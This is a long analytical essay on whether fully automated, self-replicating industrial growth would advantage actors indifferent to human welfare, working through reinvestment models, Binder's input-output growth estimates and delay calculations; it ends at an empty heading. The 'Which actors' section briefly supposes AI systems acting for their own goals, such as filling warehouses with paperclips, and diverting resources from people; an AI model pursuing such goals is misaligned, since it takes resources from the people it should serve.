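# Whether rapid automated economic growth gives an advantage to actors indifferent to human welfare

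## The claim, its steps and the terms needed to judge it

Until now, the supply of workers has limited economic growth, because a country can build more factories but cannot produce more workers the same way. If artificial intelligence and robots could do every task in production, including making more robots, that limit would disappear, and an economy could grow about as fast as its machines could build copies of themselves. Some researchers think output could then double every year or so, whereas in rich countries it now takes decades to double.

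One worry is that rapid automated growth would favour the actors who care least about people's wellbeing. People need food, houses, medicine and schools, and steel that goes into a hospital cannot also go into a factory. An actor who gave no weight to wellbeing could build the factory instead of the hospital, grow faster than more generous rivals and eventually out-arm them.

In a simple example, two states have the same robots and factories, enough for either state to double its output every year if it reinvests everything in more of them. The first state does so, while the second spends half its output on its people and doubles only every two years. The first state produces twice as much as the second after two years, four times as much after four years, and 32 times as much after ten. (The ten-year figure is arithmetic, not a forecast, since raw materials, technology and the slower state's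 policy could all change long before then.) The first state grows faster because its government has fewer things to pay for, and nobody has to be cruel for this to happen. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives nearly the same example.

### Growth, doubling and reinvestment

Full automation means that machines can do every task production requires, including making more machines. No economy is fully automated today, and the claim is about what would follow if one were.

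The reinvestment share is the fraction of output that an actor uses to build more productive capacity instead of consuming it. It is currently low. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an essay for general readers, puts consumption at about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. The share is low partly because people like consuming and partly because a new factory is of little use without workers to staff it. Full automation would remove the second reason, so the reinvestment share would matter much more in an automated economy than it does in ours.

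The growth rate is the proportion by which output rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate. At 3% a year, an economy doubles in about 23 years. Very fast growth is easier to describe with a continuously compounding rate. The doubling time is then 0.69 divided by the rate, so an economy growing at a rate of 0.8 a year doubles in about ten months.

The von Neumann growth rate, which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute, is the fastest steady rate at which an economy with given production methods can expand if it reinvests all its output. Under full automation, and counting output after the replacement of worn-out machines, an actor's growth rate is roughly its reinvestment share multiplied by this maximum rate. An actor that reinvests half its output therefore takes about twice as long to double as one that reinvests everything.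 While both actors grow, the ratio of their sizes stays constant if they reinvest equal shares, but grows exponentially in favor of the one that reinvests more if they don't. The worry that indifferent actors gain an advantage depends on this exponential growth.

### Five conditions

The story of the two states packs several separate propositions together. Each of them could be false while the others are true.

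1. Reinvesting more must raise the growth rate, and go on raising it for long enough to matter.
2. Spending on people must cost enough growth to make a difference.
3. The faster grower must pull away from its rivals, and they must fail to catch up through trade, copying, hiring or theft.
4. Output must convert into military power.
5. Actors indifferent to welfare must be more willing or more able than others to do all this.

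The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* sets out the standard doubt about reinvestment, which is diminishing returns. Output can be written as Y = A·K^α, where K is the stock of machines, A is their productivity, and α measures how much output rises as machines are added. If α is exactly 1, doubling the machines doubles output, and the share of output reinvested permanently sets the growth rate. If α is even slightly below 1, each new machine adds less than the one before, and growth eventually fades. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore depend on α being no lower than 1.

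That objection seems right about the very long run but much weaker about a contest between rivals. In the textbook version of the model, an actor that reinvests twice as large a share of its output as its rival ends up with an economy larger by a factor of 2^(α/(1−α)). With α at one-third, a usual value for economies that still need workers, the factor is 1.4. With α at 0.9 it is 512, though that gap would take a long time to develop. Growth eventually stops in both cases, but the final gap depends so heavily on α that how close full automation would bring α to 1 matters more than whether it reaches 1 exactly. Economists have not settled this. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* surveys models whose outcomes range from a falling growth rate to infinite output in finite time.

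The cost of supporting people is easy to overstate, because a fixed standard of living takes a shrinking share of output as the economy grows. If a decent standard takes half of output in the first year, it takes about 3% after output has doubled four times. Welfare-minded governments might raise the standard as output grows, though. In Binder's illustration, an economy reinvests half its output, and both its output and what it delivers to people double every 20 months.

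A further step in the argument is that the faster-growing actor pulls away from its rivals. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that the leading country in AI could come to out-produce everyone else combined, but only if it tried hard to do so. Even then, a larger economy would not immediately give it a stronger military. Weapons compete with factories for the same steel and machine tools, so a state that reinvested everything would have no bigger an arsenal than when it began, and a slower-growing rival that stopped to arm could attack it early. Binder is surely right that military power "still rests on industrial capacity", but his growth calculations do not cover how large a lead in production decides a war or how fast an actor can turn machine shops into arms factories. Both are open questions.

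Advocates of the claim tend to assume the last condition, about who would do the building. An indifferent ruler has output to spare, but indifference does not determine how it is used, and spending it on palaces and parades would slow growth just as spending it on hospitals would. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production once robots and factories can build more of themselves. But a regime can be authoritarian or indifferent without being both. Binder expects competition to push most countries and companies to reinvest. If all of them did, caring and indifferent actors would behave alike, and people everywhere would receive a smaller share of output. That might be a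 bad outcome, but indifference would bring no advantage, contrary to the claim.

All five conditions have to hold at once. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. This figure is only an illustration, because the conditions are not independent and most of them come in degrees. It shows why the plausibility of each step is not enough reason to accept the conclusion.

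### Indifference, ruthlessness, patience and ambition

People who argue for the claim often move from an actor who does not care about humans to one who kills them, sometimes within a few lines. In the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader wondered how output could double every month when nobody wants that many cars. Another replied by describing automated factories on an alien planet whose native creatures are unimportant. If the creatures sit on resources the factories need, the builder can pay them, trick them, push them out or kill them, and growth continues in each case.

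Paying them is compatible with mere indifference. Here, a welfare-indifferent actor is one that gives no weight to human wellbeing except where it serves the actor's other aims. Such an actor may keep bargains and obey laws for as long as that is useful. Tricking, expelling or killing them requires ruthlessness, which is a readiness to coerce, dispossess or harm people whenever that serves the actor's aims. An actor can have either trait without the other. A government devoted to its own citizens can be ruthless towards foreigners, and a company that cares about nobody can go decades without robbing anyone. The two traits also call for different evidence, because the growth advantage of indifference comes from not spending money on human welfare, while any advantage of ruthlessness comes from taking things or removing opponents. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith similarly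 distinguishes valuing growth for its own sake, being willing to lie and cheat, and bearing the burden of protecting fragile humans.

Patience is a third trait, and it may affect reinvestment more than the other two. Economists measure it with a discount rate, ρ, the rate at which an actor marks down benefits because they come later or may never come. In the Ramsey model, the standard account of how much a planner should save, the best growth rate is (r − ρ)/η, where r is the von Neumann growth rate and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer for η was 1.35. With that value and an r of 0.8 a year, a benevolent planner with a discount rate of 0.02 would reinvest about 72% of output. A dictator who cares only for his own luxuries and fears a coup, with roughly a one-in-three chance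 of losing everything in any given year, has a discount rate of about 0.4 and would reinvest about 37%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that an indifferent actor can grow more slowly. A patient actor who cares about people can also postpone most of the spending on them until the race is over. For that reason, Carl Shulman argued on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) that caring would be almost no competitive disadvantage in a race to settle the stars.

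Ambition, the wish to outgrow or dominate others, is a different trait from indifference to human welfare. An indifferent ruler may be secure and content, with no interest in a larger share of the world, while a democracy may be intensely ambitious because it is afraid. Davidson's qualification about trying hard concerns ambition, not indifference.

### Which actors

The claim changes with the kind of actor. States are the usual case, and Binder's August 2026 essay contains the plainest recent warning about them. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, he writes, and that need has supported political accountability. Full automation would end the need, and any ruler might then be as free to ignore the population as one who lives off oil revenue. He adds that none of this is inevitable, since the same machines can also build houses. Binder does not say that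 states that ignore their people would defeat states that don't. That conclusion requires combining his warning about rulers with his separate point that actors who reinvest more grow faster.

A small group that had seized power would be in a stronger position than most states. Davidson, interviewed by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility of a tiny number of people having extreme control over very powerful AI. Even lavish living for a few thousand people would take a tiny share of an automated economy's output, so the group's economy could still grow fast. AI systems acting for themselves would not need food or housing, but they might still consume resources. One with the goal of filling warehouses with paperclips would divert steel from growth, just as a hospital does.

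The best-known earlier version of the idea is about companies. Scott Alexander published it in 2016 as *Ascended Economy?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He begins with a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants a car to drive her child to football. Then an algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, a program replaces the executive, and an automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated firms. Each replacement makes financial sense, but the result is a growing economy of companies that trade with one another and serve no human.

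Alexander illustrates the mechanism with two firms. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade and expand indefinitely without anyone wanting more of either product. He then gives a counterargument. The first companies had to sell to people, later companies had to sell to those companies, and the same holds for shareholders, so every chain should end in a human being. A closed loop would have to arise by accident, or through a long series of firms, each slightly misaligned with the one before. Someone might also create a non-human entity with goals of its own, such as an automated charity that funds mathematics, but Alexander reasons that if it held 0.1% of the wealth, it would steer only about 0.1% of the economy.

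That last reassurance is weaker if growth rates differ. If the charity reinvests everything and doubles its wealth every year, while the owners of the other 99.9% consume half their returns and double theirs every two years, its wealth would match theirs in about 20 years, provided that the law protects its property and nobody copies it. Alexander did not expect his scenario to come true, because he thought superintelligent AI would arrive before anyone could build a whole economy around less capable machines.

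### The broader claim about ruthless power

The claim about growth often accompanies a more general thesis that advanced technology favours ruthless uses of power. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy by making an educated, free population an advantage to a country, and that AI seems likely to reverse this. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe case in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

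This broader thesis could be true even if the growth claim is false. Cheap surveillance and robot soldiers might let a ruler crush all opposition in an economy that is not growing. The growth claim could also be true without the broader thesis, if an indifferent company outgrew every rival without breaking a law. A tyrant who survives through new technology is evidence for the broader thesis, but his survival does not show whether his economy grows faster than his neighbours'.

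## Estimating how fast an automated economy could grow

No country has grown fast indefinitely by reinvesting more of its output. Economists usually explain this with a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. A small change to that model shows what full automation would alter.

### Reinvestment with and without workers

Solow's model adds the number of workers, L, to the earlier formula for output, which becomes Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), with α at about one-third. Each year the country adds a share s of its output to its stock of machines, K, and loses a fraction δ of the stock to wear, so the stock changes by sY − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of the stock:

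g = sA(L/K)^(1−α) − δ

With L and A fixed, the first term shrinks as machines accumulate, and growth stops once each year's investment is only enough to replace the machines that wear out. A country that raises s grows faster for a while and ends up richer, but its growth rate falls back to zero. Rich countries keep growing because better technology makes each worker about 2% more productive each year.

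Robots that can do everything a worker does would remove L from the problem. Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case as Y = AK + BL, in which robots and workers are interchangeable and B is the output of one worker. Once robots far outnumber people, the second term hardly counts. Output is then simply AK, which is why economists call this the AK model. The stock changes by sAK − δK, and dividing by K gives:

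g = sA − δ

K no longer appears on the right-hand side, so growth does not slow as machines accumulate. A now has a concrete meaning, which is how many machines a machine can build in a year. If A is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, an economy that reinvests everything grows at 0.8 a year and one that reinvests half grows at 0.35, and each keeps its rate for as long as A and δ stay the same. (The slower rate is less than half of 0.8 because s is here a share of output before the replacement of worn-out machines.)

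Trammell and Korinek point out that this can happen even if machines replace workers only in making more machines. The stock of machines can then grow at a rate of sA − δ while restaurants and nurseries still depend on people. An actor trying to out-build its rivals would need to automate mines, foundries and construction, but not services such as hairdressing.

Land and minerals might limit growth in an automated economy, as workers do in Solow's model. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely soon, since natural resources account for less than 5% of income and humanity uses energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. They do expect resources to slow growth somewhat. If resources kept a 5% share of income, output per machine would fall by about 30% over ten doublings of the number of machines. Growth would then depend on technology in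 the very long run, as it does now, but productivity growth of 1% a year would support output growth of 20%, compared with 1.5% in Solow's model.

### The fastest rate at which machines can copy themselves

The AK model treats all machines as a single good that makes more of itself. Real machines need steel, motors and electricity, and an economy can expand only as fast as its scarcest input allows. Von Neumann's model includes many goods. *Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) describes the problem as finding the largest factor by which an economy can expand its use of every good each year while producing all of them itself. The model assumes that doubling every input doubles every output, that nothing comes in from outside, and that producers can only use goods made in the previous period.

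Suppose an economy has only machines and steel, and machines never wear out. A machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes a year. A machine in a workshop uses 20 tonnes a year to build two more machines. Call the number of mill machines m, the number of workshop machines w and the yearly growth factor G. The economy can grow steadily by G if:

machines: m + 3w ≥ G(m + w)

steel: 10m ≥ G·20w

The left-hand sides are what the economy has at the end of the year, and the right-hand sides are what it needs to run everything G times larger. At the largest possible G, both conditions hold exactly. The steel condition then gives m = 2Gw. Substituting this into the machine condition gives 2G² − G − 3 = 0, so G is 1.5 and the best mix is three mill machines for every workshop machine.

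With 300 machines in mills, 100 in workshops and 2,000 tonnes of steel in stock, the workshops build 200 machines in a year and the mills make 3,000 tonnes of steel. The economy then has 50% more of both, and it can repeat this growth every year. Dividing the machines differently gives slower growth. With an even split, the workshops run short of steel and growth settles at about 37% a year. With nine-tenths of the machines in mills, steel piles up unused and growth is only 20% a year.

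For a real economy, the recipes come from input-output tables, a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Statisticians ask businesses what they bought and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. One entry might give the electricity that smelters bought for each dollar of aluminium they sold. Binder recounts that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. That is impressive, but the projection covered only five years in an economy that still ran on human labour.

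### Binder's calculation from US data

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the steel-and-machines calculation for 398 goods. He starts from the 2017 US tables, which record the materials and services each industry uses up. A growing industry also needs buildings and equipment, so he adds official estimates of each industry's capital and how fast it wears out, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures. These estimates cover only about 70 industries, so he assigns each more detailed industry the average of its group. He also counts roads, water systems and public power plants, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He then sets consumption and foreign trade to zero and finds the mix of industries that can expand fastest together.

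If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, this economy would grow at 0.61 a year. Most factories stand idle for much of the week, but robots could keep them running. Running every plant around the clock with breaks for maintenance, which Binder calls emergency utilisation, raises the rate to 0.85. Running them without any breaks would raise it to 1.38.

Automated labour would still cost money, because the robots and computers have to be built. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000 and assumes that it does the work of about four full-time employees. A server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 employees. These costs lower the growth rate at emergency utilisation only slightly, to 0.788 a year. This is his central rate before he allows for depletion and delays, at which output doubles in about ten and a half months.

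The pessimistic version assumes that robot bodies cost ten times as much and that replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. The economy then doubles in just over two years at present hours, or in a year and a half at emergency utilisation. In Binder's figures, these tenfold increases cut the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.46, although he writes in his August essay that they would not affect growth significantly. After five years, an economy growing at the higher rate would be about five times as large as one growing at the lower rate. A factor of ten may also be too small to cover the uncertainty, because the estimate of the human brain's computing power that he relies on, from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

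Rapid growth would use up the best mines first. Copper is the most serious case among the bulk metals. The ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would need about 3.3 times as much mining capital per tonne. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, iron is plentiful, and mining is a small part of the economy, so he estimates the loss from more expensive metals at only about 0.02 a year.

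Oil is a bigger problem, because remaining reserves could support one doubling of the world's capital stock but not a fivefold increase. Burning enough coal to make up the difference would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore also calculates growth rates for economies that run entirely on electricity from nuclear plants or from solar panels with four hours of battery storage. These power sources need more capital per unit of energy, so growth is considerably slower.

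Construction also takes time, and the steel in a half-built factory produces nothing. This delay matters little at ordinary growth rates, but an economy that doubles every ten months forgoes more than a doubling on resources tied up for two years. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Six months is quick, since most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

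| Assumptions, all at emergency utilisation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing at central cost | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Robots and computing at ten times that cost | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Central cost, all energy from nuclear power | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Central cost, all energy from solar power with batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Central cost, mining and fossil fuels twice as capital-intensive | 0.70 | 1.0 |
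| The same, with construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 |

The last row is Binder's summary figure, and it looks too high for an economy that has stopped burning fossil fuels. He doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel, partly to account for a renewable grid, which lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.70. But his direct calculations for electrified economies give 0.45 to 0.50. If construction delays lowered those rates in the same proportion, they would fall to roughly 0.4, or a doubling every 1.7 years. That fits his remark in the August essay that electrification would bring doubling times closer to two years than one.

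The choice of country matters less. Assuming free labour and present factory hours, Binder finds an average of 0.54 a year across a group of rich countries, ranging from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France. He leaves out Britain and Ireland because their data are faulty. The sample doesn't include China, so it can't be used to compare China with the United States.

All these figures assume that robots do today's jobs in the way they are done today. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets producers choose methods that suit cheap labour. A 1947 steel mill employed far more people than a modern one but used less capital per tonne of steel, so a robot economy might benefit from returning to the older methods. Factories would also not need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. With these changes, his central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2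 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. He is most confident about removing overheads that exist only for human workers, which alone gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year after construction delays. The rest depends on how much engineers could reduce the cost of equipment by making it wear out sooner, and on economic estimates that he extrapolates far beyond the small wage changes they were based on.

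### Why the maximum is not a forecast

The figure of 0.788 is the fastest growth rate that 2017 production methods would allow if every job in the supply chain were automated, every factory kept running, every industry were in the ideal proportion and nobody consumed anything. It is not a prediction that output will double every ten and a half months once AI is good enough. Actual growth would be slower for as long as any of those conditions failed, though better production methods could raise the maximum.

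The distinction matters when comparing caring and indifferent actors, because spending on people is only one reason an economy might grow more slowly than it could. In the steel-and-machines economy, splitting the machines evenly reduced the growth rate by a quarter, even though nothing was spent on people. A government that spent nothing on welfare but invested badly could easily have a slower-growing economy than one that paid for hospitals and invested well.

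Today's economy is also far from the mix of industries that would grow fastest. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of US output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how quickly a planner could make that change while holding consumption at today's level. He measures the economy's size by energy output, since everything needs energy and power plants are slow to multiply. With robots and round-the-clock operation from the first day, energy output doubles in 2.4 years if new plants start work instantly and in about four years with realistic construction delays. The next doubling takes roughly half as long. Early on, the industries that make machinery and metals are so small that raising the reinvestment share above about 70% doesn't speed up growth.

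A simpler model in the same post helps show why the transition takes years but not decades. Investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13% of output, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. The smaller investment delays the doubling by only about seven years because most of the automated sector's growth comes from reinvesting its own output.

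Binder assumes a planner with perfect foresight and robots that are mature from the start, and both assumptions make the transition look faster than it would be. However, an economy close to full automation would probably have already shifted towards making robots and chips, which would make the transition faster. Four or five years for the first doubling seems a reasonable reading of his results, but it could take much less or much more time.

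### Forethought's stages and doubling times

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts from an earlier point, when AI can think as well as people but robots still can't do all physical work. AI systems first watch human workers through cameras and tell each one what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, better management would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work once desk jobs had gone. Robots then replace the workers, and factories begin to build more factories. In the last stage, which they call nanotechnology, machines become so small that they can copy themselves within days or weeks, as fruit flies do.

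The tenfold gain is probably too generous. In Solow's formula, doubling the number of manual workers without giving them more machines raises output by only about 60%. The threefold gain from better-run firms depends on the gap between the top firms and the average. In the official US data that Binder uses in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the leading plants in an industry get only about 50% more out of their inputs than the average plant. He judges that AI could close about a third of that gap. The rest reflects location, pricing and data errors, which better management would not change.

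Forethought estimates the first doubling time for robots in two ways, one of which compares what US factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of capital, so factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less by assuming that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive.

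The other estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories built within weeks, which would be very expensive. Allowing for this expense raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheaper AI engineering lowers it to about one. The main text gives a doubling time of around a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years", which indicates how rough the calculations are. The paper predicts that growth will speed up later, as experience makes robots cheaper to build.

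*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar estimate with a simpler calculation. If automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

These estimates are better seen as one line of reasoning worked out at several levels of detail than as independent confirmation of each other. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory value, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series. The estimates also share the assumption that AI can run any machine at least as well as a person can. Binder's version is the most useful because it shows which assumptions most affect the growth rate. Factory hours, the source of energy and the cost of computing each change it by 40% or more, while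 the supply of metals hardly affects it.

### Objections to rapid growth

Some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that workers who had lost their jobs to machines could do them. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. The reply is much weaker if people had to do one task in three, because production could then only triple before it ran short of people. It also assumes that an accountant who lost their job could do whatever work is left, which is plausible for loading lorries but much less so for repairing chip-making equipment. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes a model in which automation causes a short surge of very fast growth even though some tasks still need people, provided that the automation happens quickly, for instance within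 ten years. Such a surge would be temporary, unlike growth in the AK model, but it could still decide a contest between rivals.

A reader of Binder's posts suggested that semiconductor production might be too complex to double every year. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that this seemed unlikely because chips are such a small part of the capital stock, but said he had not looked into it in detail. Their small share isn't much reassurance, because all goods expand together in von Neumann's model, so the slowest good to expand limits the rest, however little it costs. Binder's answer holds only if spending more on chip factories makes them multiply faster, which is what the reader doubted. Binder accepts that growth would be much slower if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, though he expects such costs to fall quickly.

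Governments might also block the build-out. Binder thinks regulation would slow it but not stop it, because the profits would go to whichever state or country allowed it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that a country that waived building permits would soon have most of the world's industry. Both arguments are weaker for small countries than for large ones. The growth calculations assume an economy that makes everything it needs, but very few countries produce their own chips, machine tools and turbines, so a small state that welcomed robots would still have to buy them from states that might refuse to sell.

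Firms may be slow to adopt the technology. Binder calls a few years of delay a rounding error, given that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable when predicting whether the industrial explosion will happen at all, but much less so when predicting who comes out ahead, since by his own account a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A difference in how quickly two countries adopt the technology could matter more than any difference in what they spend on their people.

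Many economists expect none of this. Binder cites a 2024 analysis by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, which put AI's contribution to US output at about 1% over ten years. Binder says this figure assumes that AI would stay roughly as capable as it was in 2023. If so, Acemoglu estimates what limited AI would do to an economy that still depends on workers, while Binder estimates what would happen if that dependence ended. Their measures also differ, because Binder counts physical output rather than its monetary value. If factories made a thousand times as many cars, the price of cars would collapse, so measured GDP would grow much less than car production.

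Economic models may also be unreliable when pushed this far. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, the 2023 review behind Epoch AI's summary, defines explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its previous peak within a year, and it warns against high confidence because the models have never been used under such conditions. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate, one participant argues that every economic model leaves things out, and that the omissions become more dangerous the further the model is from the world it describes. His opponent answers that growth has accelerated before, above all in the Industrial Revolution. That history shows that acceleration is possible, but it is little evidence that output could double every year. Binder's method avoids some of the problem, since the amount of iron in a tonne of steel doesn't depend on the growth rate. But no one has seen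 398 industries expand sixteenfold in step, and no table includes the shortages and accidents that would come with such an expansion.

### How far automation had come by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, nobody had come close to automating a whole supply chain, and automation was much further along in computer work than in factory work. Binder, writing in August, reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code and that AI systems have begun to prove open conjectures in mathematics. But he says current systems "are not close to AGI", by which he means AI that can do people's jobs at a competitive cost. His attempts to automate his own job failed, and he compares an AI agent running a small shop to a child with a lemonade stand. These are one person's impressions, but Binder expects an industrial explosion and has no obvious motive to play down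 the technology.

Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Those prices make the $30,000 in Binder's model seem conservative, but no robot on sale can do everything a factory worker does. Forethought put the number of humanoid robots ever built at under 100,000 in 2025, while Binder's transition requires more than 20 million by about its fourth year.

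Binder argues that the obstacle to automating skilled physical work is the lack of an AI that can control the machines, not the machines themselves. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons operate with them, so machines can already do skilled work under skilled control. He expects any AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate a robot too, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move.

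Forethought is more cautious and expects physical work to be automated later than desk work, partly because recordings of people doing physical tasks are scarce and expensive to collect. Evidence from 2026 fits that order: programmers are handing over their work to AI, while warehouses and building sites still depend on people. It is unknown how long this gap will last. Until it closes, Solow's model remains the better guide to physical production, and a government that neglected its workers' health and training would reduce its own output.

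## Calculating how much growth is lost by spending on people

Full automation would end the return a country now gets from keeping its workers healthy and trained. How much growth the country would then lose by spending on people depends mainly on whether that spending rises with output or stays the same.

### A fixed share of output

Let g be the growth rate at full reinvestment and c the share of net output that a state always gives to its people. A rival that starts at the same size and spends nothing on people is e^(cgt) times as large after t years, and this ratio grows without limit.

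Binder gives doubling times of roughly a year at full reinvestment and 20 months at half. If two rivals start at equal size and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, they will have grown 32-fold and 8-fold after five years, and 1,024-fold and 64-fold after ten. The first rival's lead therefore grows from fourfold to sixteenfold. Both doubling times are rounded, however, and the rounding affects these ratios. Halving reinvestment should exactly double the doubling time, and the ten-year lead would be 32-fold with doubling times of 12 and 24 months but 64-fold with 10 and 20. That the gap widens is a much safer conclusion than any particular ratio.

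A state that gives people a small share of its output falls behind slowly. If economies double every 12 months, a state that gives people a tenth of its output will have an economy half the size of a rival's that gives them nothing after ten years. Growth would also eventually reach a physical limit, though Trammell and Korinek's figure for sunlight allows about twelve doublings of energy use first. When the faster economy has completed all twelve doublings, one that gives away half its output is 64 times smaller, and one that gives away a twentieth is only about a third smaller.

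### A fixed amount

Suppose instead that people receive the same quantity of goods every year, however large the economy becomes. If K is the stock of machines and C is the yearly bill, measured in machines, the stock changes by:

K′ = gK − C

A stock of C/g machines produces exactly enough to pay the bill. The state can set those machines aside for good, and everything above them grows at the full rate g, as if there were no people to support. If the bill takes a fraction c of net output at the start, the machines set aside are a fraction c of the original stock K₀, so:

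K(t) = K₀[c + (1−c)e^(gt)]

After a few doublings the constant c hardly counts. The state is then as large as an indifferent rival that started with only 1−c as many machines. Its delay is the time that the smaller stock would have needed to grow to K₀:

delay = −ln(1−c)/g

If output doubles every 12 months, the growth rate g is 0.69 per year. Spending a fixed amount equal to half of initial output on people eventually puts an actor one year behind a rival that spends nothing on them, and spending four-fifths puts it about 2.3 years behind. The ratio of the rival's output to the actor's settles at 1/(1−c), where c is the spending as a share of initial output. This ratio is two to one for the smaller amount and five to one for the larger.

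| Years | No spending on people | Half of output, always | Fixed bill, half of initial output | Fixed bill, four-fifths of initial output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 16.5 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 | 513 | 206 |

(The column for half of output uses Binder's 20 months. The others use a 12-month doubling.)

The result also holds in a model without robots. *Economic growth with subsistence consumption* (Steger, 2000) adds a minimum living standard to the AK model to study poor countries, and the minimum does not affect the long-run growth rate. It can slow growth badly in the early years. In one of Steger's examples, a country that starts with about 1% of its income to spare takes nearly 200 years to get halfway to its long-run growth rate, which is a little over 2% a year. An economy able to double annually,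 starting with the same share to spare, would get halfway to its own long-run rate in about seven years.

The delay therefore depends heavily on how close spending on people comes to initial net output. Spending 90% of net output causes a delay of 3.3 years and spending 99% causes one of 6.6 years, while a state that spends all of it never grows. Today's rich countries are near that limit. If consumption took 80% of output and replacing worn-out equipment took 12%, consumption would be 91% of net output and the delay would be about three and a half years. Robots that kept idle factories running would lower that percentage by raising output.

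A state would not have to take all its spending on people from the automated sector. Existing farms, houses and clinics could support people for some years while the automated sector reinvested everything it made, although the old economy would then have less to invest in robots. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investment from the old economy makes the automated sector larger at any given time without changing its long-run growth rate. A fixed amount of spending on people makes the sector smaller, also without changing that rate.

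The delay in years is proportional to the doubling time. If output doubles every 1.7 years, a state that spends four-fifths of its initial output on people falls nearly four years behind an indifferent ruler who spends nothing, but the ruler's final lead is still five to one. If the state spends half, population growth of 1% a year adds only about a week to the delay. An indifferent ruler would probably still spend something on palaces and bodyguards. If this takes a fixed fifth of the ruler's initial output, the lead over a state that spends half on people falls from 2 to 1.6.

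### Misreading the delay

Early growth figures can make a delay look like a permanent difference in growth rates. With a fixed bill of four-fifths of its starting output, the caring state grows by 20% in its first year while its rival doubles. After ten years the rival is only five times as large, because the caring state's growth rate rises every year as the bill shrinks relative to output. Projecting the first-year rates forward would make the rival 165 times as large. Early figures also barely distinguish a fixed bill of half the starting output from a fixed share of half of output each year. Under either policy, the state is about 1.5 times its starting size after one year, but after ten years the fixed bill leaves it eight times as large as the fixed share would.

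The delay can still matter even though it is bounded, because a contest may be decided early, for example if the leader uses its advantage to take territory or cut off supplies. In the fourth year, the state with a bill of four-fifths is adding machines almost as fast as its rival in percentage terms, but it has only a quarter of its rival's output, which would put it at a disadvantage if it had to fight that year.

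### Wants that rise and then level off

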